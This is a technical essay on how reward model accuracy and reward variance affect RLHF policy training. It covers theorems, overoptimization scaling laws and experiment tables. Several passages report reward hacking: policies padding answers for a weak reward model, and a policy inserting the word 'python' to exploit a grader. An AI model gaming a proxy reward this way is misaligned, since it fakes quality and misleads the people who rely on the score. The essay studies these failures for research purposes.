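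There is some indirect evidence that more compute can make up for slow learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this kind of training. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve whose parameters separate the ceiling on performance from how efficiently compute moves the policy toward it. Several common choices, including the order of the prompts and the way the algorithm normalizes advantages, changed mainly the efficiency. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. Both findings are reasons to accept slow early learning when there is enough compute to keep training. However, the runs used verifiable rewards, and none of them compared a slow reward model with a fast one. The extra compute can also be very large. In the linear classifier described earlier, cutting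 the reward standard deviation to a tenth makes training take roughly a hundred times as long.

### One benchmark for every policy

Accuracy is also practical to measure because preference labels don't depend on which policy the reward model will train. A laboratory can score a reward model once, on a fixed set of answer pairs, and publish a number that everyone can use. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, does this for chat, safety and reasoning prompts. Reward variance, by contrast, depends on the reward scale, and measuring it requires samples from the policy being trained.

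### Why perfect accuracy is enough for best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Razin and colleagues, who otherwise argue against relying on accuracy alone, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

Call the sampled answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and the selected one $\hat y$. Since the two rewards order every pair the same way, the answer with the highest proxy reward also has the highest ground truth reward:

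$$r_G(x,\hat y)=\max_{i}\,r_G(x,y_i)$$

No reward model can select anything better than the best answer in the sample. This holds for every sample, so it also holds on average.

The proof doesn't use the size of the gaps between scores. In the earlier example of two summaries and a piece of gibberish, the wide-gap and narrow-gap models make the same selections, and with four samples both return the faithful summary 93% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds a constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but drawing more samples can't make its selections systematically worse.

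Policy gradient does use the gaps between rewards, so the narrow-gap model gives a weaker initial gradient, and Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. If the objective includes a KL penalty, longer training doesn't remove the whole difference. At $\lambda=0.1$, the optimal policy gives the faithful summary almost every time under the wide-gap model, but still misses the main point 27% of the time under the narrow-gap model. The ranking alone determines the optimal policy only when there is no penalty.

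### Reward overoptimization

No learned reward model ranks perfectly, and the strongest evidence that ranking errors matter comes from optimizing a policy against an imperfect reward model for too long. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect, which researchers had often seen but seldom quantified. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers from the policy, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N.

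The proxy reward kept rising. The ground truth reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the change in ground truth reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, but in both, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the damage that builds up with distance. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and has a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the height of the peak and the distance the policy can move before reaching it. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so a larger reward model helped by allowing more optimization before the damage outweighed the gain.

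Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data. This suggests that a test on labeled pairs can predict robustness, although the test measured loss rather than accuracy. The pairs came from the policy itself, which also matters.

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the ground truth reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting answers whose proxy reward is one point higher then raises the expected ground truth reward by

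$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. The gain shrinks but never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to answers unlike those on which the reward model learned. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, its scores may keep rising with length long after the extra words have stopped helping.

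In their experiments, a KL penalty helped no more than early stopping would have, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. This is awkward for the accuracy view, because training longer to make up for a weak gradient conflicts with stopping sooner to make up for an imperfect ranking.

Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. On medical prompts, the ground truth score peaked at 31% around step 240, then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

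The 2022 formulas left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this with a model in which the ground truth rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ and the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, the gain is limited to about

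$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Each half of the minimum has a simple source. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on very rare answers, which gives the limit in $K$. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the data can't reveal anything better than the best of those, which for normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$ above the average.

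The practical advice is to let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller $K$ wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter model as ground truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak reward, even when label noise had changed a third of the preferences. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the KL-penalized optimum, and left policy training to future work. The law therefore describes how far a policy can safely go, but not how long gradient steps take to get there.

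### Reward models from 7B to 72B

A more direct test is to train several reward models in the same way and use each to train the same policy. Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA did this in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) with reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. All four started from the same family of language models and learned from preference data by the Bradley-Terry method. Their RewardBench scores rose with size: 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2.

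The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each reward model and evaluated the policies on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best result under style control, which separates the substance of an answer from its style. It also scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition than the policy trained with the 7B reward model, while results on code differed by less than 1%.

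Under the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its ArenaHard score dropped substantially once the evaluation controlled for style. Training also stayed stable for only 350 steps. Adding a KL penalty, averaging the loss differently and capping extreme rewards together extended this to 950 steps. With the 72B reward model, a different policy trained stably without these measures and performed about as well as it did with them.

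These results fit the accuracy view, since the reward model that ranked best helped most and the one that ranked worst was the easiest to exploit. Yet the problem was hard to predict from a score of 92. Wang, Lee and colleagues report that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produce poor policies, but that the highest-scoring model doesn't always produce the best one. They suspect that the benchmark is nearly saturated above 90, and that susceptibility to hacking matters more there than another point of accuracy. A reward model's size may also change the spread of its scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate accuracy. Other studies have also found that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to how well the trained policies perform.

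### Accuracy on which answers?

Ranking accuracy is measured over a distribution of answer pairs, and changing that distribution can change how a reward model is judged. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. The initial policy gives the best and second-best answers 49% of the time each, and the worst answer 2% of the time. The reward model orders the two common answers correctly but scores the rare one highest.

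The reward model orders 92% of pairs of different answers correctly when the pairs come from the initial policy, but only 33% when all three possible pairs count equally. Once training has led the policy to give the rare answer 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, accuracy on the policy's own pairs has fallen to 3%, although the reward model itself hasn't changed.

During training, the reward model scores only on-policy answers, so in principle its accuracy on those answers is what matters. Benchmarks mostly measure off-policy accuracy, meaning accuracy on answers from other models. The two measures can rank reward models differently. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on dataset pairs was 13 percentage points more accurate off-policy, but 7 points less accurate on-policy, than one trained only on the initial policy's answers. Reward models that did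 well off-policy but badly on-policy were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking.

Measuring accuracy on-policy is therefore the obvious fix, but it gives up the convenience of a shared benchmark. Each new policy needs new samples and labels, which go out of date as the policy changes during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

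### Equally accurate reward models can teach differently

Even on the right distribution, accuracy counts every misordered pair the same, while optimization does not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study reward models that contain the right scores but assign some of them in the wrong order. They assume that the ground truth rewards of the initial policy's answers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A function $f$ turns each ground truth reward into a proxy reward without changing the overall spread. The KL-penalized optimum then has an expected ground truth reward of

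$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{u/\lambda}\,du}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)}$$

The exponential gives far more weight to answers with a high proxy reward. At $\lambda=0.1$, an answer at the top counts about 150 times as much as one in the middle.

Consider one reward model that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers and another that reverses the better half. Each misorders a quarter of all pairs, so both have an on-policy accuracy of 75% at the start. The formula gives these expected ground truth rewards, from an initial value of 0.50:

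| KL coefficient $\lambda$ | Perfect ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

With a weak penalty, the first reward model works as well as a perfect one. The second produces the overoptimization curve, a modest rise followed by a fall almost back to the start. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most important thing for a reward model is to distinguish excellent answers from good ones.

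An error also matters more if the policy can learn to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to include the word, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 0.6%. Such an error can have little effect on the grader's accuracy score at the start of training, when few answers contain the trigger.

A defender of accuracy can account for these results by giving more weight to pairs that include the best answers or answers the policy is likely to reach. But two reward models that order every pair identically, as the wide-gap and narrow-gap models do, will have the same accuracy under any weighting.

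## The case for reward variance

Razin and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue that because training runs are short, how quickly a reward model improves the policy matters as well as how accurately it ranks outputs. In a short run, a reward model with a perfect ranking but low reward variance may barely change the policy, while a less accurate one with higher variance may clearly improve it.

### An example with three answers

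Suppose a tabular policy, which has one trainable logit per answer, gives a weak answer 60% of the time, a fair answer 30% and an excellent answer 10%. Their ground truth rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the policy starts with an expected ground truth reward of 0.25. Reward model A scores the answers 0, 0.02 and 0.04 and orders every pair correctly. Reward model B scores them 0.2, 0 and 1, so it wrongly ranks the weak answer above the fair one.

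Without a KL penalty, each logit moves at a speed equal to the answer's probability times its advantage under the reward model. Each unit of movement changes the expected ground truth reward by the answer's probability times its advantage under the ground truth. Write $V_G$ for the expected ground truth reward, and $A_P$ and $A_G$ for the proxy and ground truth advantages. Then

$$\frac{dV_G}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,A_P(y)\,A_G(y)$$

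| Answer | Probability | Ground truth reward | Score, A | Score, B | Contribution, A | Contribution, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.000900 | 0.001800 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.000225 | −0.004950 |
| Excellent | 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.000225 | 0.005850 |
| Initial rate of gain | | | | | 0.00135 | 0.00270 |

Expected ground truth reward initially rises twice as fast under model B as under model A, although B ranks one pair of answers in three wrongly. Because of this mistake, training makes a fair answer less likely when it should become more likely. The large gap B puts between the excellent answer and the others more than makes up for this, and B's lead grows with time. In a numerical solution of the equations, the expected ground truth reward reaches 0.5 after about 10 units of time under B and about 185 under A.

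The reward variance is 0.00018 under A and 0.0756 under B. This 420-fold difference in variance produces only a twofold difference in the initial rate, partly because some of B's variance comes from scoring the fair answer incorrectly.

An objection to this example is that model A's scores could be rescaled. They are the ground truth rewards divided by 25, so multiplying them by 25 would cut model A's time from 185 units to about 7 and put it ahead of B. This may work less well in practice, where the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from samples. Variance can also be low without a small reward scale, as it was for the narrow-gap model in the earlier summary example, which used the whole range from 0 to 1.

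### Why a slow start stays slow

A small gradient at the first step could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that low variance prevents this in any language model that chooses its tokens with a softmax. Let $v_0$ be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the time $t_\Delta$ at which the expected reward on a prompt has risen by $\Delta$:

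$$t_\Delta\;\ge\;\frac{1-e^{-\Delta/9}}{8L^2\gamma^2}\cdot v_0^{-1/3}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, and $\gamma$ is now the maximum of the Jacobian norm from the earlier gradient bound over all prompts and all training times up to $t_\Delta$. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The result applies to gains in the proxy reward, the ground truth reward or any other reward between −1 and 1, and the prompt doesn't have to be in the training set. It is this general because the proof works by limiting how far the weights can move. If the weights have hardly moved, the policy can't have improved much on any of these rewards.

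The gradient can grow quickly only if the objective's higher derivatives are large. They are small when the variance is low, because nearly all the probability lies on answers with rewards close to the average. Shifting probability among these answers changes neither the average nor the spread by much.

The proof makes this precise by following the variance $v$ during training, with the KL penalty counted as part of the reward. The gradient of the objective has length at most $12L\gamma\,v^{1/3}$. The variance has its own gradient, of length at most $2L\gamma\,v$ apart from a KL term that can only slow the variance's growth. Multiplying the two limits gives

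$$\frac{dv}{dt}\;\le\;24L^2\gamma^2\,v^{4/3}\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad v(t)\;\le\;\frac{v_0}{\big(1-8L^2\gamma^2v_0^{1/3}\,t\big)^3}$$

The variance can't take off until $t$ approaches $1/(8L^2\gamma^2v_0^{1/3})$, and this time is long if $v_0$ is small. Until then, adding up the gradient over time limits the distance that the weights travel. Multiplying this distance by $6L\gamma$, the steepest possible slope of any reward between −1 and 1, limits the gain to

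$$9\,\ln\frac{1}{1-8L^2\gamma^2v_0^{1/3}\,t}$$

Setting this equal to $\Delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the theorem.

The dependence on variance is weak. Because of the cube root, a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time only tenfold. For a tabular policy, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound that involves only the prompt in question:

$$t_\Delta\;\ge\;2\,|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(1-e^{-\Delta/2}\big)\cdot\frac{1}{\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r_P(x,y)]}$$

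$|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of training prompts. In the three-answer example, a gain of 0.25 takes at least 17 units of time under A and at least 0.9 under B. The actual times are both about ten times longer. For a language model that writes up to 512 tokens, the factor $8L^2$ alone is about 2 million, so the general bound can't predict training time, but it does show that the minimum time grows without limit as the variance approaches zero.

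The KL penalty hardly affects this result. It weakens the bound only if $\lambda$ exceeds $21/\Delta$, which is always above 10, and the experiments below used $\lambda = 0.05$. A more serious gap in the argument is that $\gamma$ could grow during training and speed up learning despite the low variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it unlikely in practice because variance predicted the rise in reward well in their experiments.

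In theory, two other methods help escape a flat region, but neither is practical for language models. Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that has one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, that matrix has almost 8 quintillion entries. An entropy bonus often makes no noticeable difference in text generation because there are so many possible answers.

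### How a perfect ranking can teach arbitrarily slowly

Theorem 2 relies on the fact that a reward model can rank answers in any order while giving them nearly equal scores. To make training slow, Razin and colleagues give every answer a score between 0 and $1/T$, in the correct order. The reward variance is then at most $1/T^2$, and by the tabular bound the training time is at least proportional to $T$. Since $T$ can be arbitrarily large, training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

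They compare it with a reward model that is wrong about almost everything. This model gives a score of 1 to one answer, $y^*$, whose ground truth reward exceeds the policy's initial average by more than the desired gain. It ranks all other answers in the wrong order, with scores between 0 and $p_0$, the initial probability of $y^*$. The average reward is higher than any of these low scores, so $y^*$ is the only answer with a positive advantage. Its probability $p$ grows at a rate at least proportional to $p^2$. With a small enough KL penalty, the policy reaches the desired gain in a time of order $1/p_0$.

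The inaccurate model can order a pair correctly only if the pair includes $y^*$. Of the $|\mathcal{Y}|(|\mathcal{Y}|-1)/2$ possible pairs, $|\mathcal{Y}|-1$ include $y^*$, so the model's accuracy is at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, or 0.2% for a prompt with 1,000 possible answers.

The full version of the theorem covers almost any combination of accuracies, including an accurate reward model that trains a policy quickly and an inaccurate one that trains it slowly, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues conclude that at almost every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

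The inaccurate model also succeeds because its top-ranked answer is good. If it gave the score of 1 to a terrible answer that the policy produced equally often, the variance would be just as high and the policy would learn that answer just as fast. Learning from the inaccurate model is fast only if the policy already produces $y^*$ reasonably often. If $y^*$ appears once in a million samples, $1/p_0$ is a million and learning takes very long.

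### Why the best reward model depends on the initial policy

Suppose a geometry problem has two good solutions, one that uses algebra and one that uses a diagram. One reward model gives the algebraic solution a score of 1 and everything else −1. Another does the same for the diagram solution. If a policy produces the algebraic solution 20% of the time and the diagram solution once in a million attempts, the reward variance is 0.64 under the algebra model and 0.000004 under the diagram model. For a policy with those two probabilities swapped, the variances are swapped too.

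Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove Theorem 3. They define two groups of initial policies, each of which gives one of two good answers a probability of at least some constant $c$ and the other a probability of at most $1/T^2$. The mismatched reward model then has a variance of at most $8/T^2$, and training with it takes time at least proportional to $T$. Training with the matching one takes a time that doesn't depend on $T$, again if the KL penalty is small enough. All policies in both groups start with the same expected ground truth reward, so a better start doesn't explain the difference.

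A benchmark that ranks these two reward models without reference to a policy must therefore be wrong for one of the groups. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models could reduce the risk, since they are less likely to all produce low reward variance for the same policy. But real reward models overlap far more than these two, so only an experiment can show how much the choice of policy matters in practice.

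The halves of Theorems 2 and 3 that guarantee fast learning hold only for tabular policies. Proving such a guarantee for a neural network is hard because the objective isn't concave, so gradient ascent can get stuck or slow down. A tabular policy also can't learn about one answer from another, as a language model can. Razin, Wang and their coauthors therefore turned to experiments with real language models and sampled gradients.

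### One policy, seven rewards

The main experiment used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with ranked answers. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, provided the ground truth reward and relabeled all the preferences. Filtering left 33,135 prompts for training reward models and 8,284 for reinforcement learning. The initial policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, finetuned with supervised learning on 10,000 examples from a different dataset, AlpacaFarm.

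Razin and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their preference pairs. The share of prompts with a pair of answers from the initial policy was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, and the remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback answers. A sixth reward model was perfectly accurate but flat, because it used the ground truth reward but scaled it by 0.001 on half of the prompts. For comparison, they also trained a policy directly on the ground truth reward.

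| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts, then put all the rewards on one scale by dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. This makes the total variance 1, so the variances in the table can be read as shares of the total. About a quarter of the ground truth's variance is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, because some prompts get higher scores than others. The policy can't learn from differences between prompts, since the advantage compares each answer only with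 others to the same prompt. For the reward model trained entirely on on-policy pairs, 63% of the variance is between answers to the same prompt, where the policy can learn from it.

The flat model is an unusual case because it gives almost no signal on half of the prompts and an ordinary signal on the rest, whereas the reward in the three-answer example is uniformly weak. Training with the flat model is therefore much like training on half as many prompts. According to Razin and colleagues, changing the share of prompts or the factor of 0.001 didn't significantly alter the results.

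They trained each policy with RLOO, using two sampled answers per prompt. One advantage is then the difference between the two rewards and the other is its negative, so the average squared advantage is exactly twice the reward variance.

The proxy reward rose fastest under the reward models with the highest variance. After one epoch, the six proxies ranked in the same order by variance as by gain in proxy reward. Over the whole run, the flat model raised the ground truth reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy raised the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. All five learned proxies had higher variance than the ground truth, which fits the theory.

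The gap was larger in another experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model finetuned on UltraFeedback. The learned proxies had variances of 0.69 to 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the ground truth.

Each prompt gets two answers, so two epochs in the team's training software equal one full pass over the prompts. The proxy's lead over the ground truth therefore occurs only very early in training.

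### How much weight the correlations can bear

The most quoted result is the correlation between each property of a reward model and the gain in ground truth reward after one epoch. For Pythia-2.8B, the correlation was 0.834 for reward variance, −0.283 for on-policy accuracy and 0.940 for a measure that averages variance with accuracy. Razin and colleagues also ran four variants of the experiment with Pythia-1B.

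| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Finetuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Different ground truth model | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Different reward normalization | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |

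Each coefficient is calculated from only six reward models, the five learned ones and the flat one. With so few, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.834 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. The variants with Pythia-1B have much lower, though still positive, coefficients for variance. Variance predicts the gain in the proxy reward far more reliably, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98.

Among the five learned models, variance also can't be separated from on-policy accuracy. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, both fall steadily as the share of on-policy pairs falls, and their correlation is 0.999. The negative coefficient for on-policy accuracy comes from the flat model, which has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance.

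Razin, Wang and their coauthors also report rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. Only one ranking of the six models by gain in ground truth reward after one epoch is consistent with all of these correlations. The model with 50% on-policy pairs produced the largest gain, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the flat model, and finally the model with no on-policy pairs. Without the flat model, variance and on-policy accuracy each have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain.

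The evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy comes mainly from one reward model built for the purpose. This is better evidence than a single point in a correlation usually is, because the researchers changed the variance deliberately and left the ranking intact. But it shows only that removing the signal from half of the prompts slows learning, even if the ranking remains perfect. It doesn't show that a reward model with a variance of 0.63 will generally teach better than one with 0.55, and in this experiment the model with 0.55 taught better.

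This helps explain the combined measure's success. The 50% model had slightly lower variance than the 100% model but was 13 percentage points more accurate on UltraFeedback answers. The combined measure failed only for the policy finetuned on UltraFeedback, where the learned models' variances were too similar to tell the models apart, probably because finetuning had made the policy's answers resemble those in the dataset.

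The variant with a different normalization is harder to explain. It divided each model's rewards by the square root of its average initial variance, which gave all the models the same average variance during training. Variance on the original scale still correlated at 0.936 with the gain in proxy reward. Something other than the overall size of the training signal must account for this, perhaps how variance is distributed over the prompts.

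### Public reward models and six policies

To test whether the best reward model depends on the policy, Razin and colleagues trained six initial policies with each of four public reward models. The reward models' RewardBench scores were 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, 88.4 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B, 74.5 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B and 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B. Four of the policies were Pythia and Llama models after supervised finetuning on UltraFeedback. The other two were Llama models that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The table gives the gain in ground truth reward after two epochs, averaged over three runs.

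| Initial policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

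RM-Gemma-2B shows the risk of choosing a reward model by variance alone. It had the highest reward variance for all six policies and always produced the largest gain in proxy reward. But it was the least accurate on every policy's answers, at 64% to 68%, and its gain in ground truth reward was the smallest for four of the six policies. With Pythia-1B, it raised the proxy reward by 0.474 and the ground truth reward by only 0.108. GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest variance of the four reward models, raised them by 0.322 and 0.176.

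Three different reward models are each best for at least one of the six policies, as Theorem 3 would suggest. Still, a developer who chose by RewardBench score would have done fairly well, because the top scorer, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, is best for four of the six, and some of the differences are within the variation between runs.

Variance doesn't fully explain the exceptions either. With Pythia-2.8B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B had slightly higher variance and on-policy accuracy than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, yet produced a noticeably smaller gain. The experiment is stronger evidence that the policy matters than that reward variance is the reason.

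The variance of a reward model depends on the policy. Under GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the reward variance is 0.562 for the finetuned Llama-3.2-1B and 0.323 for the instruction-tuned version. The gain is also less than half as large for the instruction-tuned model, although that may be because it had less room to improve.

When the team repeated the tests on the three 1-billion-parameter policies with GRPO, the best reward model again differed between policies. But for the finetuned Llama model, the four gains were too close to tell which was largest.

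### What changes in longer training

The advantage of a high-variance proxy over the ground truth is temporary. In the main experiment, which ran for six epochs, the ground truth reward leveled off sooner when training used the learned proxies than when it used the ground truth. Razin and colleagues warn that with further training on a proxy, the ground truth reward may eventually fall because of reward hacking. High variance therefore matters more in a short training run, since a long one gives ranking errors more time to do damage.

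Accurate reward models also tend to be more KL efficient, meaning that the policy moves less far from its starting point to reach the same ground truth reward. This was true even of the perfectly accurate but flat model. In the three-answer example, the KL divergence from the initial policy when the expected ground truth reward reaches 0.5 is also lower under the accurate model A (about 0.27) than under model B (about 0.33). Training with model B reaches that reward far sooner, but it makes the fair answer less likely, so the probability of the excellent answer has to rise further to compensate.

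## The case for separating useful from spurious variance

RM-Gemma-2B was a poor teacher despite its high reward variance, possibly because variance counts every difference between scores, including those between equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model oversensitive if it often scores equally good answers differently. They argue that policies learn to exploit these differences, which may explain why some reward models that imitate human preferences almost perfectly are poor teachers.

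### Two sources of variance

Suppose a prompt asks for a player who has won a singles title at Wimbledon. The policy answers "Roger Federer" 40% of the time, "Serena Williams" 40% of the time and "Tim Henman", who never won one, 20% of the time. A reward model scores the three answers 1.0, 0.4 and 0. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between the two correct answers (0.6) is larger than the gap between Williams and Henman (0.4).

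The average reward is 0.56, so "Serena Williams" has an advantage of −0.16, and training makes this correct answer less likely. With a KL penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, the optimal policy outputs Federer about 400 times as often as Williams, although the two answers are equally good and were equally likely before training.

The law of total variance splits the reward variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r_P]=\mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[r_P\mid r_G]\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[r_P\mid r_G]\big]$$

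The first part comes from differences between quality levels, and it is useful as long as better answers score higher on average. The second comes from differences among answers of the same quality and is spurious. In the Wimbledon example, the useful part is 0.078 and the spurious part is 0.072, so almost half of the variance carries no information about correctness. Once the policy stops naming Henman, all of the remaining variance is spurious, and training continues to make the policy more likely to answer Federer.

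### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues replace ranking accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than some tolerance $\epsilon$. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within $\epsilon$ of each other:

$$D(\epsilon)=P\big(r_P(y)-r_P(y')>\epsilon\mid r_G(y)>r_G(y')\big)$$

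$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon)=P\big(|r_P(y)-r_P(y')|\le\epsilon\mid r_G(y)=r_G(y')\big)$$

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. At a tolerance of zero, ranking accuracy is a weighted sum of the two measures. If $q$ is the share of pairs in which both answers are equally good, then

$$\mathrm{acc}=q\,\mathrm{Spec}(0)+(1-q)\,D(0)$$

The first term appears because a pair of equally good answers counts as correctly ordered only if the proxy also scores them equally. Most benchmarks contain only pairs with a clear winner. On these benchmarks $q=0$, so accuracy equals discriminative ability and oversensitivity is not measured.

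Ties are common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% among closely matched pairs. A continuous reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so its specificity at zero tolerance is practically zero. At a tie rate of 21.1%, its accuracy could not exceed 78.9%, even if it ordered every other pair correctly. Two answers from the same policy may well tie more often than answers from two different models.

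### Why perfect discrimination leaves oversensitivity

To show that the problem doesn't depend on ranking errors, Viswanathan and colleagues analyze a simple model in which every answer is either bad ($r_G=0$) or good ($r_G=1$):

$$r_P(y)=s\,r_G(y)+d+\eta(y)$$

Here $s$ is the average gap between good and bad answers, $d$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is noise spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The scores of good answers begin where those of bad answers end, so discrimination at zero tolerance is perfect.

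If $\epsilon$ is measured in units of $s$, the difference between two noise terms has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1. This gives

$$D(\epsilon)=1-\tfrac12\epsilon^2,\qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon)=2\epsilon-\epsilon^2$$

With a small tolerance, most equally good answers count as different. At $\epsilon=0.1$, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%. A larger tolerance raises specificity, but fewer of the real differences are detected. The average of the two measures is highest, at 5/6, when $\epsilon=2/3$. A binary reward with its threshold exactly between the two groups scores 1 on both measures.

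The threshold has to fall between the bad answers and the good ones. If it falls in the middle of the good answers' range, half of all pairs of good answers receive different rewards, and half of the good answers receive the same reward as the bad ones.

The noise model also shows why oversensitivity may do more harm later in training. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are good, the useful variance is $p(1-p)s^2$, while the spurious variance stays at $s^2/12$. Spurious variance is then 25% of the total when half of the answers are good, 64% when 95% are good and 89% when 99% are good. Group normalization can magnify the remaining variance even when it is mostly spurious.

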